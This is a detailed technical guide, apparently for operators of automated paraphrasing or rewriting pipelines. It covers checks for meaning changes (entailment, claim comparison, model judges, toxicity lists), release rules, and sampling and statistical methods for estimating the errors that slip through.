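The average can also hide a serious error. If 19 sentences score 0.95 and a false accusation scores 0.05, the average is still about 0.91, so the operator should look at the lowest score. A faithful sentence can also fail when it combines facts from two source sentences, neither of which entails it alone. AlignScore, from 2023, reduces this problem by comparing each sentence with a longer passage of the source. Its training also included several related tasks, such as fact-checking and paraphrase detection, and so covered more kinds of text pair than that of an ordinary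 entailment classifier.

MENLI, also from 2023, uses entailment to score translations and summaries. Combining existing similarity scores with it made the scores 15% to 30% more robust against planted errors. However, an entailment model in Frias's audit did well on one collection of texts and scored close to chance on another, so an operator needs to test such a model on texts from the pipeline before relying on it.

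### Compare the claims one by one

To find out which part of a rewrite is wrong, a program can split both texts into short claims. FActScore, a 2023 method for checking biographies written by language models, does this with a generated text and then looks up each claim in a reference such as Wikipedia. In a paraphrasing pipeline, the source takes the place of Wikipedia, and the comparison should again run both ways:

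support = claims in the rewrite that the source supports / all claims in the rewrite

coverage = claims in the source that the rewrite preserves / all claims in the source

The list of failed claims is more useful than either fraction, because a rewrite with 19 correct claims and one that invents a crime still has a support of 95%.

The splitting step can introduce errors. "Prosecutors say the treasurer took the money" might become the claim "The treasurer took the money", and a rewrite that doesn't mention the prosecutors would then pass the check. In the obituary, a program might record that Calder saved Marsh's life and drop the "may". The instructions for this step should require each claim to keep its speaker, its degree of certainty and any conditions.

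Questions are another way to compare claims. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, wanted to help English speakers judge translations into languages they cannot read. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the facts in the English source, and an entailment classifier removes any that appear to contradict it.
2. A second model writes questions about the source, using the remaining facts as a guide.
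3. The second model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the text.
4. A program measures how similar the two answers are.

A pipeline that rewords English text can skip the back-translation and answer the questions directly from the rewrite. For the obituary, a useful question would be "Who taught Leo Marsh to box?" The source's answer is Ruth Calder, but the rewrite with swapped roles does not say that anyone taught him. Questions written from the source may miss material the rewrite added, so the program should write some from the rewrite too.

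The method clearly separated planted spelling mistakes from planted changes in meaning, with the answers' word overlap averaging 0.82 for the former and 0.50 for the latter. For real errors in biomedical translations, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.74 for the mildest errors and 0.69 for critical ones.

Ki and colleagues also tested whether the method would accept or reject the same biomedical translations as professional annotators. It agreed with them on 75.75% of translations, while the best existing score agreed on 68.85%. But a simpler rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, agreed on 74.19%. The method asked an average of 3.4 questions per text, so few translations could have had more than five differing answers, and the simpler rule must have accepted nearly all of them. Much of the 75.75% agreement may therefore be due to most of the translations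 being acceptable.

The method also had difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". If each answer gets its own call, a sentence of about 25 words needs roughly nine calls to a language model, so the method is better suited to texts already flagged by a check that uses less compute.

### Ask a model judge to name the difference

A model judge compares the source with the rewrite and reports what changed. It can use context that the simpler checks ignore, but its output depends on the prompt, the order of the texts and the choice of model.

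Belem and colleagues tried several designs before choosing the judge they used to measure certainty. They first asked a small model to give each sentence a separate score for certainty. On pairs in which they had deliberately changed the certainty, the median difference in score was about zero. Showing the model both sentences together worked better. The table gives the number of correct answers for 100 pairs of each kind, counting an answer only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the texts:

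| Planted change | gpt-5.4-nano | gpt-5.4-mini | gpt-5.4-mini, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less certain | 52 | 88 | 99 |
| More certain | 69 | 80 | 91 |
| No change | 76 | 73 | 62 |

When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it found more real changes but recognised fewer of the unchanged pairs. The researchers read more than 60 of its contradictory answers and found that it often described a difference as minimal but still picked a side.

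The final judge's answers also depended on the order of the texts. When asked in both orders, it gave conflicting answers for 7% to 13% of the paraphrased scientific findings and 10% to 18% of the news versions, depending on which model had written the rewrites. It tended to examine the second text more thoroughly. A stronger model, used to settle these cases, still gave conflicting answers on about a third of them. Asking in both orders doubles the number of queries, but it shows the operator which answers are unreliable.

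### Validate the judge against people

To test whether the judge's ratings matched those of human readers, the team selected 240 pairs of texts. After removing people who failed quality checks, they had ratings from 129 annotators, who each compared 20 pairs on the judge's five-point scale. This gives about 11 ratings per pair.

The annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Because comparing the judge with one person would reveal little, the researchers compared it with the annotators' average answer, and compared each annotator with the average of the others. The judge's rank correlation was 0.47, while the annotators' correlations averaged 0.34.

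A correlation of 0.47 still leaves many disagreements, so the judge is better for estimating a whole pipeline's error rate than for making a final decision about one text. The annotators were university-educated Americans reading scientific findings, so their answers do not show that doctors would agree with the judge about radiology reports.

Operators can use the same procedure on a smaller scale. Several people label a sample of rewrites without seeing the judge's answers, and the operator checks whether the judge agrees with their consensus at least as well as the individual labelers do. The sample needs enough harmful changes in meaning to show what the judge misses, because a judge that approves everything will mostly agree with people on a sample where almost every rewrite is faithful.

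### How judges handle small but important edits

Asking whether two texts have the same meaning is a poor prompt, even when the change is easy to describe. In Kaliutau's test with one false detail per passage, the judges first received a general question about meaning. They then received the same texts with a checklist that covered facts, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and cause. The table gives the share of false passages that each judge approved:

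| Judge | Only the false detail changed | Surrounding text also reworded | Reworded text, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

The checklist takes almost no extra effort and made a large difference. Gemma still approved almost a quarter of the false passages, but it had also written the reworded text. The experiment can't show whether it favoured its own writing or was simply a weaker judge, but using different models for rewording and checking avoids the first problem.

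One of DeepSeek's answers shows why the judge should name each difference. The source sentence began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version had "always" instead of "often". Without the checklist, DeepSeek detected the change but labelled it a minor shift and approved the reworded passage. An operator can avoid this by prompting the judge to quote the two differing phrases and classify the change, then using a fixed rule to decide which types of change to reject.

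A strict prompt can also reject good rewrites. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed. Kaliutau did not test faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so the false alarm rate for ordinary rewrites is unknown. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) suggests how high it can be. Two judges assessed 529 edited reviews whose correct labels came from human annotators. Together they rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the successful ones. They rejected some of the successful edits for poor fluency or for changes that the human labels did not cover. In a separate test, the judges accepted 52% to 88% of minor factual changes, partly because their instructions allowed small changes of meaning.

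To measure which edits judges notice, Chen and colleagues asked seven judges from different companies whether a claim went further than its evidence, then edited the claim and recorded how often the verdict changed. Three people had independently checked whether each edit made the claim stronger or broader.

| Edit to the claim | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantity word, such as "all" for "some" | 44.5% |
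| Claim extended to another field | 44.5% |
| Conditions removed | 37.9% |
| One observation presented as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Claim extended to more people or cases | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Harmless change of order, style or format | 2.9% to 8.4% |

The low rates in the last row show that harmless edits rarely changed the judge's verdict. That isn't enough to show the judge is dependable, because a judge that always gives the same answer would do even better on that row. A test therefore needs harmful edits as well as harmless ones.

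These judges assessed the two versions separately, and the experiments on certainty suggest that a judge should do better when it compares source and rewrite side by side. But the judges missed removed hedges more often than any other change, and these are among the easiest changes for a word list to find, so it is worth keeping the rule-based check even when a pipeline has a judge.

### Planted errors are easier to find than real ones

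Machine translation researchers have worked for years on a similar problem, called critical error detection. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) describes the errors to be detected as mistakes that alter meaning, such as invented content, mismatched names and flipped negations. WMT21, a widely used test from 2021, covers errors involving toxicity, safety, names, sentiment and numbers.

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) compares several detectors on this test and two others, all using English-to-German translations. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The first two models received only a short instruction, while the others were also trained on labelled examples.

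| Detector | WMT21 | WMT22 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| XLM-R-large, trained | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o was almost perfect on SynCED-EnDe, which contains artificial errors checked by people, but weak on WMT21, where the changes of meaning are subtler. Unclear labels in WMT21 may explain part of the gap, since even a perfect detector scores badly if the labels are wrong. Newer models would probably score higher on these tests, but Ki and colleagues also saw results fall sharply when they moved from planted to real errors. An operator who tests a judge only on planted reversals will therefore probably overestimate how many real errors the judge will find.

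The table also shows that XLM-R-large, a small model, beat GPT-4o on WMT21 and WMT22 after training. Anyone running a pipeline on many similar texts could collect and label its errors, then train a small detector on them. The gains may not carry over to other material, because the training and test data came from the same three collections.

### Look for insults that are not in the source

Some errors need their own check because a single word can do serious harm. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defines added toxicity as toxic language that appears in a translation but not in its source. The definition also suits paraphrases. A simple check searches both texts for listed profanities, slurs and common insults, and flags any that appear only in the rewrite.

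The researchers translated about 473,000 short English sentences about people, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. None of the English sentences contained a listed word. The share of translations that did ranged from 0% to 5% across languages, and was below 1% in all but 13. Some insults were mistranslations, such as a Catalan word for "bastard" in place of "gangly". In other cases, the system inserted a vulgar word that corresponded to nothing in the source. The mistranslations resemble the spinner's choice of "useless" for "dead", and the insertions resemble the details that language models invent.

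A word list can wrongly flag only a small share of sentences and still produce mostly false alarms when real insults are rare. When people checked the list method in eight translation directions, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of sentences in five of them and missed fewer than 3% of cases in all eight. But *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports that 80% to 84% of the flagged items in translations from English were false alarms. For example, if 2 of 1,000 rewrites contain an added insult, a list that finds both but also flags 1% of the other 998 makes 2 correct flags and about 10 false alarms, so about 83% of its flags are wrong.

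The false alarms in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) included "vegas" and the Spanish word for apes. When the source and the paraphrase are in the same language, a check can avoid many of these by ignoring words that already appear in the source. The remaining flags should be few enough for a person to read.

Word lists miss insults that contain no listed word, as *ReSeTOX* (2023) points out. "Useless" is an ordinary word and may well be absent from a list of profanities. The alternative is a classifier that gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The program then calculates

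added toxicity = score of the rewrite − score of the source

The tone check should run on each sentence separately, since one insult may hardly affect the score of a long article. A classifier may still miss mild insults, such as "stingy" in place of "careful with money". For texts about named people, the operator can also ask the model judge to list the words that describe each person and report any that are more negative in the paraphrase.

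### Reversed and softened feelings

A rewrite can reverse the sentiment of a text without using an insult. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021) describes how Facebook once translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested him. Sentiment reversals, like other reversals, hardly affect similarity scores. In 100 restaurant reviews, changing one word to reverse the opinion gave average scores within 3 points out of 100 of those for a harmless one-word change.

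A program can use a sentiment classifier to rate how positive or negative the original and the paraphrase are, and flag large differences. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) proposes adding a similar measure of "sentiment-closeness" to ordinary translation scores. The comparison works best on reviews and opinions. In an obituary, the death may make every version sound negative, so an added insult may not change the rating much.

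Language models often make the opposite error and remove hostility, as they did in the chains of repeated rewrites. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four small models to polish messages while keeping their meaning. They tested how well a classifier could rank the polished messages by the toxicity that people had seen in the originals. On messages polished by Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier kept only 42% of the ranking ability it had on the originals. In one message, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became a neutral remark that another incident was only a matter of time. Llama also removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it.

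The loss depended on the method. Qwen3 14B changed 10% of the words and preserved nearly all of the signals measured, including toxicity and politeness. Back-translation through German changed 21% of the words and preserved at least 89% of each signal. Rewording alone therefore does not explain the loss. Chen and Chen attribute it to polishing, in which a model removes shouting, swearing and other forms that style guides discourage.

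The toxicity comparison should therefore also flag large drops, unless the operator wants politer text.

### One sentence through all five checks

The table shows what each check should find in the three faulty obituary rewrites, based on how the checks work. A real classifier or judge may do worse.

| Check | "Useless at 81" | "Saved his life" without "may" | Boxing roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
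| Comparison by rule | Misses it, because the names, numbers and "may" match | Catches the missing "may" | Misses it, because all the details match |
| Entailment, source to rewrite | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Entailment, rewrite to source | Catches it, because the death is missing | Misses it, because the stronger claim entails the weaker one | Catches it |
| Claim by claim | Catches the missing death and the new insult | Catches it if the claims keep the word "may" | Catches it |
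| Model judge | Should catch it | May dismiss it as a minor change | Should catch it |
| New insults | Catches it if the list or classifier covers "useless" | Misses it | Misses it |

Entailment and the model judge look strongest in the table, but both depend on how a model reads the sentence and can fail in unexpected ways. The rule for "may" is much narrower, but it gives the same result every time, however persuasive the rest of the rewrite is. An operator can also add rules easily. For example, requiring every rewritten obituary to contain "died", "dead" or "death" would catch the first faulty rewrite, even if "useless" is not on a list of insults.

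## Deciding what to publish and estimating the errors that slip through

After the checks list the possible faults in a rewrite, the pipeline needs a rule for what to do with it. It can publish the rewrite, make a new one from the source, send both texts to a person, or publish the source unchanged. Publishing the source requires permission, which an operator with its own archive or a licensed feed may have. Without permission, the operator can link to the article under its original headline or leave the story out.

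### A release rule

The rule should be stricter for texts about deaths, accusations, medicine and named private people, called "high-risk" in this table:

| Result of the checks | Ordinary text | High-risk text |
|---|---|---|
| Off topic, cut short or garbled | Retry from the source | Retry from the source |
| Changed name, number, negation or hedge | Retry once, then send to a person | Send to a person |
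| New insult or accusation | Send to a person | Keep the original wording |
| Checks disagree, or the judge's answer depends on the order of the texts | Send to a person | Keep the original wording |
| No fault found | Publish | Send to a person or keep the original wording |

An error about a death hurts a grieving family, and one about a medicine can injure a reader. Someone can lose their job over a false accusation, and a private person has few ways to correct it in public. The pipeline should check both the source and the rewrite for these subjects and apply the strict rule if either contains one, because a rewrite can add an accusation to a harmless source or hide a death by changing "dead" to "useless".

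One serious fault should be enough to block a rewrite, even if it scores well on the other checks. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and combines several checks into one score. For one kind of planted error, a model judge flagged the fault in 58 answers, but 11 of them still passed because high scores on other checks outweighed the flag.

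The number of retries also needs a limit. Suppose that a model gets a particular source wrong nine times out of ten, perhaps because "causes" is its most likely wording for "may cause". Suppose too that the checks catch 90% of harmful rewrites and wrongly reject 3% of sound ones. With a single attempt, the chance of publishing a harmful version is 9%. If the pipeline keeps retrying until something passes, the chance is

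0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.97) ≈ 0.48

Each retry is another chance for an error to get past the checks. If two paraphrases of a source fail, the source is probably difficult for the model, and a person should look at it.

### What the checks do to 10,000 rewrites

In this example, a pipeline produces 10,000 rewrites a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. Its checks catch 90% of the harmful rewrites and wrongly flag 3% of the sound ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, all texts follow the same rule, there are no retries, and every flagged rewrite goes to a person.

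| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 299 | 344 |
| Published without review | 5 | 9,651 | 9,656 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 344 flags are correct, a precision of 13%, but the checks have cut the number of harmful rewrites that go straight to readers from 50 to 5. Precision is low mainly because harmful rewrites are rare, as with the word lists for insults.

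A reviewer who sees six or seven false alarms for every real error may start approving flagged rewrites too quickly. If reviewers wrongly approve one in ten of the harmful rewrites they see, another four or five reach readers each day, almost as many as the checks miss. The review screen should therefore show the two differing phrases side by side, and the operator should occasionally test reviewers with known errors. The calculations below assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

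After a day's review, the operator knows that the checks flagged 344 rewrites, 45 of them harmful. The checks also missed five harmful rewrites, but these don't appear in any count, so the operator has to estimate how many there are.

### Why a clean sample proves little

The obvious method is to compare a random sample of the published rewrites with their sources. Suppose that someone reads 300 and finds nothing harmful. If the true share of harmful rewrites is p, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

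(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations. For 300 rewrites, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. In the example, a 1% rate would mean publishing 97 harmful rewrites a day.

A clean sample is not firm evidence that the checks work. With only 5 harmful rewrites left, a random sample of 300 contains none of them about 86% of the time. If the checks did nothing and all 50 stayed in, the sample would still contain none 22% of the time.

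The true rate among the published rewrites is 5 in 9,656, or about 0.05%. To show with a clean sample that the rate is no higher than this, the operator needs

n = 3 × 9,656 / 5 ≈ 5,800

comparisons. At three minutes each, that is 290 hours of work. The sample is also unlikely to be clean. If the rate really is 0.05%, a sample of 5,800 contains three harmful rewrites on average and none only 5% of the time. An operator who finds exactly three can conclude with 95% confidence that between about 1 and 15 slip through each day, which is a wide range for so much reading.

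The operator can spread the reading over time, for example 200 rewrites a day for 29 days. The results can be combined only if the model, the prompt, the checks and the kind of source stay the same.

### Sampling risky texts more often

A sample finds more errors if it includes more of the texts where errors are likely. Suppose that one text in ten is high-risk and that these texts account for 40 of the 50 harmful rewrites. The checks catch 90% in both groups, so the published rewrites look like this:

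| Group | Published | Harmful among them | Sampled | Each harmful one found stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 935 | 4 | 120 | 7.8 rewrites |
| Ordinary | 8,721 | 1 | 180 | 48 rewrites |

The last column corrects for the uneven sampling. Each harmful rewrite counts as one divided by its chance of being in the sample:

estimated number missed = sum over the harmful rewrites found of 1 / (chance of selection)

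Without this correction, the operator would greatly overestimate the errors. The corrected estimate is right on average and about as precise as one from 600 randomly chosen rewrites.

Sampling too heavily from the high-risk group makes the estimate less precise. If the operator sampled 250 high-risk texts and only 50 ordinary ones, each harmful rewrite found among the ordinary texts would count as 174 in the estimate, and a plain random sample would give a more precise result. The operator should still sample from every group, because it would otherwise learn nothing about errors in the groups it left out.

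*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) studies a more refined version, which divides the items into groups and, within each group, favours those that a score marks as likely errors. This method was roughly nine times as efficient as random sampling on images of handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%, but only 1.4 times as efficient on records of customers who might default on a loan. On a small set of breast cancer cases, using the score alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the score was a poor guide to where the errors were. Pipeline operators should therefore expect a moderate gain until they measure a larger one on their own data.

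### Planting known errors to measure recall

Another way to estimate what the checks miss is to put known errors into sound rewrites and count how many the checks flag. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) traces this method to Mills, who used it in 1972 to estimate how many errors remained in a computer program. If testers find 90% of the planted errors, they have probably found about 90% of the real ones.

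For a pipeline with recall r,

number missed = number caught × (1 − r) / r

With 45 errors caught and a recall of 90%, this gives the correct answer of 5 missed errors. If the tester plants 200 errors and the checks flag 180, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 85% to 93%, which corresponds to between 3 and 8 missed errors each day. This range is much narrower than the one from 5,800 comparisons, and getting it takes far less work.

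But this estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and real errors tend to be harder. The spreadsheet paper reports that the method has worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones. In the database study, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the kind they look for, and judge-based checks stopped 70% to 90% of theirs. The same system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model itself produced. If recall on real errors in the example were 43.7% instead of 90%, catching 45 errors would mean missing about 58.

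The best errors to plant are modeled on real ones that got past the checks and turned up later through complaints or random samples. Errors that the checks flagged are less useful because the checks can already find them. The tester should delete text as well as change it. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a researcher inserted 100 errors into scientific papers, and the first set was so easy that AI models found nearly all of them. Harder errors came from removing text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. In a news rewrite, the equivalent is to remove "prosecutors say".

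A test should also include harmless edits of about the same size, to show whether the checks react to any edit at all. In the database study, the checks blocked about a third or more of the answers before anyone planted an error in them, so the raw share blocked afterwards overstated how well the checks worked. The tester should count a planted error as found only if the flag identifies that error. If a model judge does this matching, it can make mistakes. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) measured such mistakes by giving its judges descriptions of sham defects mixed with real ones, and then corrected the recall accordingly.

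Planting errors doesn't measure how often the checks flag sound rewrites. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which describes an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers, measured the system's precision by reviewing 316 of its flags by hand and its recall by planting errors. Staff who already review every flag can calculate precision from those reviews.

Planted errors must never reach readers. The safest way to keep them out is to run them as a separate batch with no connection to the publishing system.

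### Correcting the flag rate for the checks' own errors

An operator might run the checks over an archive of a million old rewrites to estimate how many are harmful, without anyone reviewing the flags. The share of rewrites flagged is a poor estimate of the share that are harmful. In the example, the checks flag 3.435% of rewrites, almost seven times the true rate of harmful rewrites.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the standard correction. Let F be the share of rewrites that the checks flag, r their recall, f the share of sound rewrites that they wrongly flag, and h the share that is really harmful. The flags come from both kinds of rewrite, so

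F = r × h + f × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (F − f) / (r − f)

and in the example

h = (0.03435 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.005

which is the correct 0.5%. The result is exact only because the example uses the true values of r and f. An operator has to measure them, and small mistakes in f matter a great deal:

| Recall used | False flag rate used | Estimated share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0% | 0.50% |
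| 80% | 3.0% | 0.56% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 1.07% |
| 90% | 3.5% | below zero |

An error of half a percentage point in the false flag rate doubles the estimated share of harmful rewrites or makes it negative, which is impossible, while an error of ten points in recall hardly changes it. If the operator measures the false flag rate on 1,000 sound rewrites and the checks flag 30 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.1% to 4.3%. The estimated share of harmful rewrites could then be anything from zero to about 1.5%.

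A 2020 study of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had this difficulty. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalysed its data and found that, depending on the test's false positive rate, the results were compatible with no infections in the county. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) adds that common shortcut formulas for the margin of error can fail in such a case. An operator with a low error rate should instead simulate many plausible values of r and f and report the range of results.

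The uncorrected flag rate is still useful as an alarm. In the example, the daily count of flags should stay between about 308 and 380 on 95% of days. If it suddenly rises to 450, something has changed in the sources, the rewriting model or the checks, and the operator should find out what before publishing more.

### Reporting results from model judges

Developers who use a language model as a judge often report its verdicts without correcting for its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, make this adjustment with the Rogan-Gladen correction. They measure the judge's error rates on a calibration set, a collection of texts that people have also labelled. Their confidence interval accounts for the limited size of both the calibration set and the set being judged. In simulations with a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and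 70% of wrong ones, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did.

The correction stays valid when harmful rewrites are more common in the calibration set than in the pipeline, as long as the judge makes the same mistakes in both. This helps when harmful rewrites are rare, because an operator can add many harmful examples to the calibration set instead of searching thousands of sound rewrites for a few.

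Lee and colleagues also give a formula for when a corrected judge produces a better estimate than human labels on a random sample. It depends on how accurate the judge is and how common errors are. In the example, even with unlimited verdicts from a judge as accurate as the checks, the corrected estimate would have nearly eight times the variance of an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. A judge that was equally accurate on harmful and sound rewrites would have to be right at least 99.5% of the time to do better than the labels alone. The checks are therefore useful for stopping harmful rewrites, but the error rate should be estimated from human labels.

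The correction can also make the worse model look better when an operator compares two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler corrected the verdicts on both models with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 22 or 33 points worse, depending on the judge, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. The shared error rates didn't fit both models because both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. An operator choosing between two rewriting models needs separate human labels for each.

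A method called PPI++ held up better in Fiedler's tests. It starts from the harmful share that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it if the judge flags more or fewer texts in the full collection than in that sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

The weight λ shrinks when the judge is unreliable, so a bad judge does little harm to the estimate's accuracy. The judge helps little when errors are rare. In the example, λ would be about 0.13, and the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 11%.

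Fiedler's checklist for reports on judges also suits a pipeline. A report should state whether the figure is raw or corrected, how many human labels it rests on, how often the judge recognises harmful texts and how often it recognises sound ones, and the margin of error. If the judge is weak, the report should claim less.

### What operators say they do

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, rewords training text on a large scale. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), its report on the model of that name, describes how a language model rephrased factual texts in various styles and from different perspectives. The pipeline split long documents into pieces, rephrased them one after another and joined the results. A "fidelity" check then compared the meaning of each rephrased passage with that of its source. The section on rephrasing doesn't give the method of comparison, the threshold or the share of passages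 that failed, so readers can't tell whether the check would detect a missing "not".

The company used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to test the effect. An early version of the model answered 23.8% correctly after training ten times on the original texts, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rephrasings. The model evidently learned more facts from varied wording, which probably wouldn't have happened if the pipeline had damaged most of the facts. But the score could rise even if a small share of the passages had become false. The team lists factual accuracy, invented content and unintended toxicity as open problems, and it rephrased each of its other large collections at most twice.

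On 1 October 2026, Google changed its guidance on AI-generated content to tell website owners that it is "critical" to "manually factcheck and review" all such content before publishing, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*. The review should also cover page titles, descriptions, alternative text for images and structured data (information about a page in a form that software can read). Google did not announce any change to how it ranks pages, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*.

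The pipeline in the example does not meet this standard, because 9,656 of its 10,000 daily rewrites go out without a person reading them. Checking them all at three minutes each would take about 500 hours a day. Adding a "human reviewed" label wouldn't meet the standard. Gary Illyes of Google has said that someone should have editorial oversight and confirm that the content is correct, and Search Engine Journal points out that this means reviewing the content, not just saying on the page that it was reviewed.

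### When review costs more than rewriting saves

An operator may object that all this checking costs more than automatic rewriting saves. The calculation is simple enough to do in advance. Assume that reviewers cost $30 an hour and need three minutes per text:

| Policy | Texts reviewed per day | Review cost per day | Harmful rewrites published per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | $0 | 50 |
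| Review flagged rewrites | 344 | $516 | 5 |
| Review flagged rewrites, and keep the original wording of high-risk texts | 279 | $419 | 1 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | $15,000 | 0 |

The table leaves out the cost of running the checks and of sampling, and it again assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewing only the flagged rewrites costs about five cents per text, so the cost objection to it is weak. The objection is much stronger against reviewing everything, as Google's guidance would require, because that costs $1.50 per text.

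The third policy does better than the second on both counts. It leaves one text in ten unreworded, and the harmful rewrites that reach readers fall from five a day to one. This depends on the earlier assumption that high-risk texts account for 40 of the 50 harmful rewrites. Each operator has to measure that share, but the principle holds wherever harm is concentrated in a group of texts that a program can recognise.

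The calculation should also include the cost of the remaining errors. If an average harmful rewrite does $500 of damage, five a day cost $2,500 a day, several times as much as the review. Much of this damage falls on people who gain nothing from the rewriting, such as the family in an obituary, so the operator's accounts will understate it.

If rewriting is worth less than these costs, the operator shouldn't rewrite. A news app can show the publisher's headline, and a hospital can have a doctor write one simplified leaflet for all patients. Where only part of a text is risky, the pipeline can copy that part word for word and reword the rest. An operator who rewords other people's articles just to get past duplicate filters may find that the business is viable only without the checks. That is an argument against the business, because the errors still do harm when nobody looks for them.

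### Records, corrections and copies

Some harmful rewrites will get through under any of these policies except perfect review of everything, so the operator needs to be able to find and correct them. For each rewrite, the pipeline should keep:

- the stored source and the exact text it published
- the model, its version, the prompt and the settings
- the result of every check, and the name of anyone who approved the text
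- every place that received a copy, including translations, headlines and summaries made from it

With these records, the operator can use one complaint to find other errors of the same kind. If a reader reports "useless at 42", the operator can search for every text in which the same program replaced "dead" with "useless". The operator should also pause the part of the pipeline that produced the error until someone finds the cause, rather than keep publishing, as MSN did at first.

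Text containing a serious error should come down as soon as a person confirms the error against the source. If the complaint concerns an accusation or a dose of medicine, it is safer to take the text down before investigating. A person should write the correction and publish it without sending it through the pipeline, which might reword it wrongly again. Silently changing the text would leave people who read the false version misinformed, so the correction should state what was wrong and what is true.

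Correcting the operator's own page does not correct copies elsewhere. Each rewrite should have a permanent identifier so that the operator can tell partner sites which text to replace or delete, and check that they have. Google lets site owners ask it to recrawl a page, which can help remove an outdated version from search results. The operator can write to other sites that have copied the text, but cannot control what they do.

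Training text is the hardest to withdraw. Deleting a false passage from the collection keeps it out of future models but doesn't change models already trained on it. Developers who reword training text therefore have to find most of their errors before training begins. They should also record which passages went into which model, so that if they find an error later, they know which models were trained on it.
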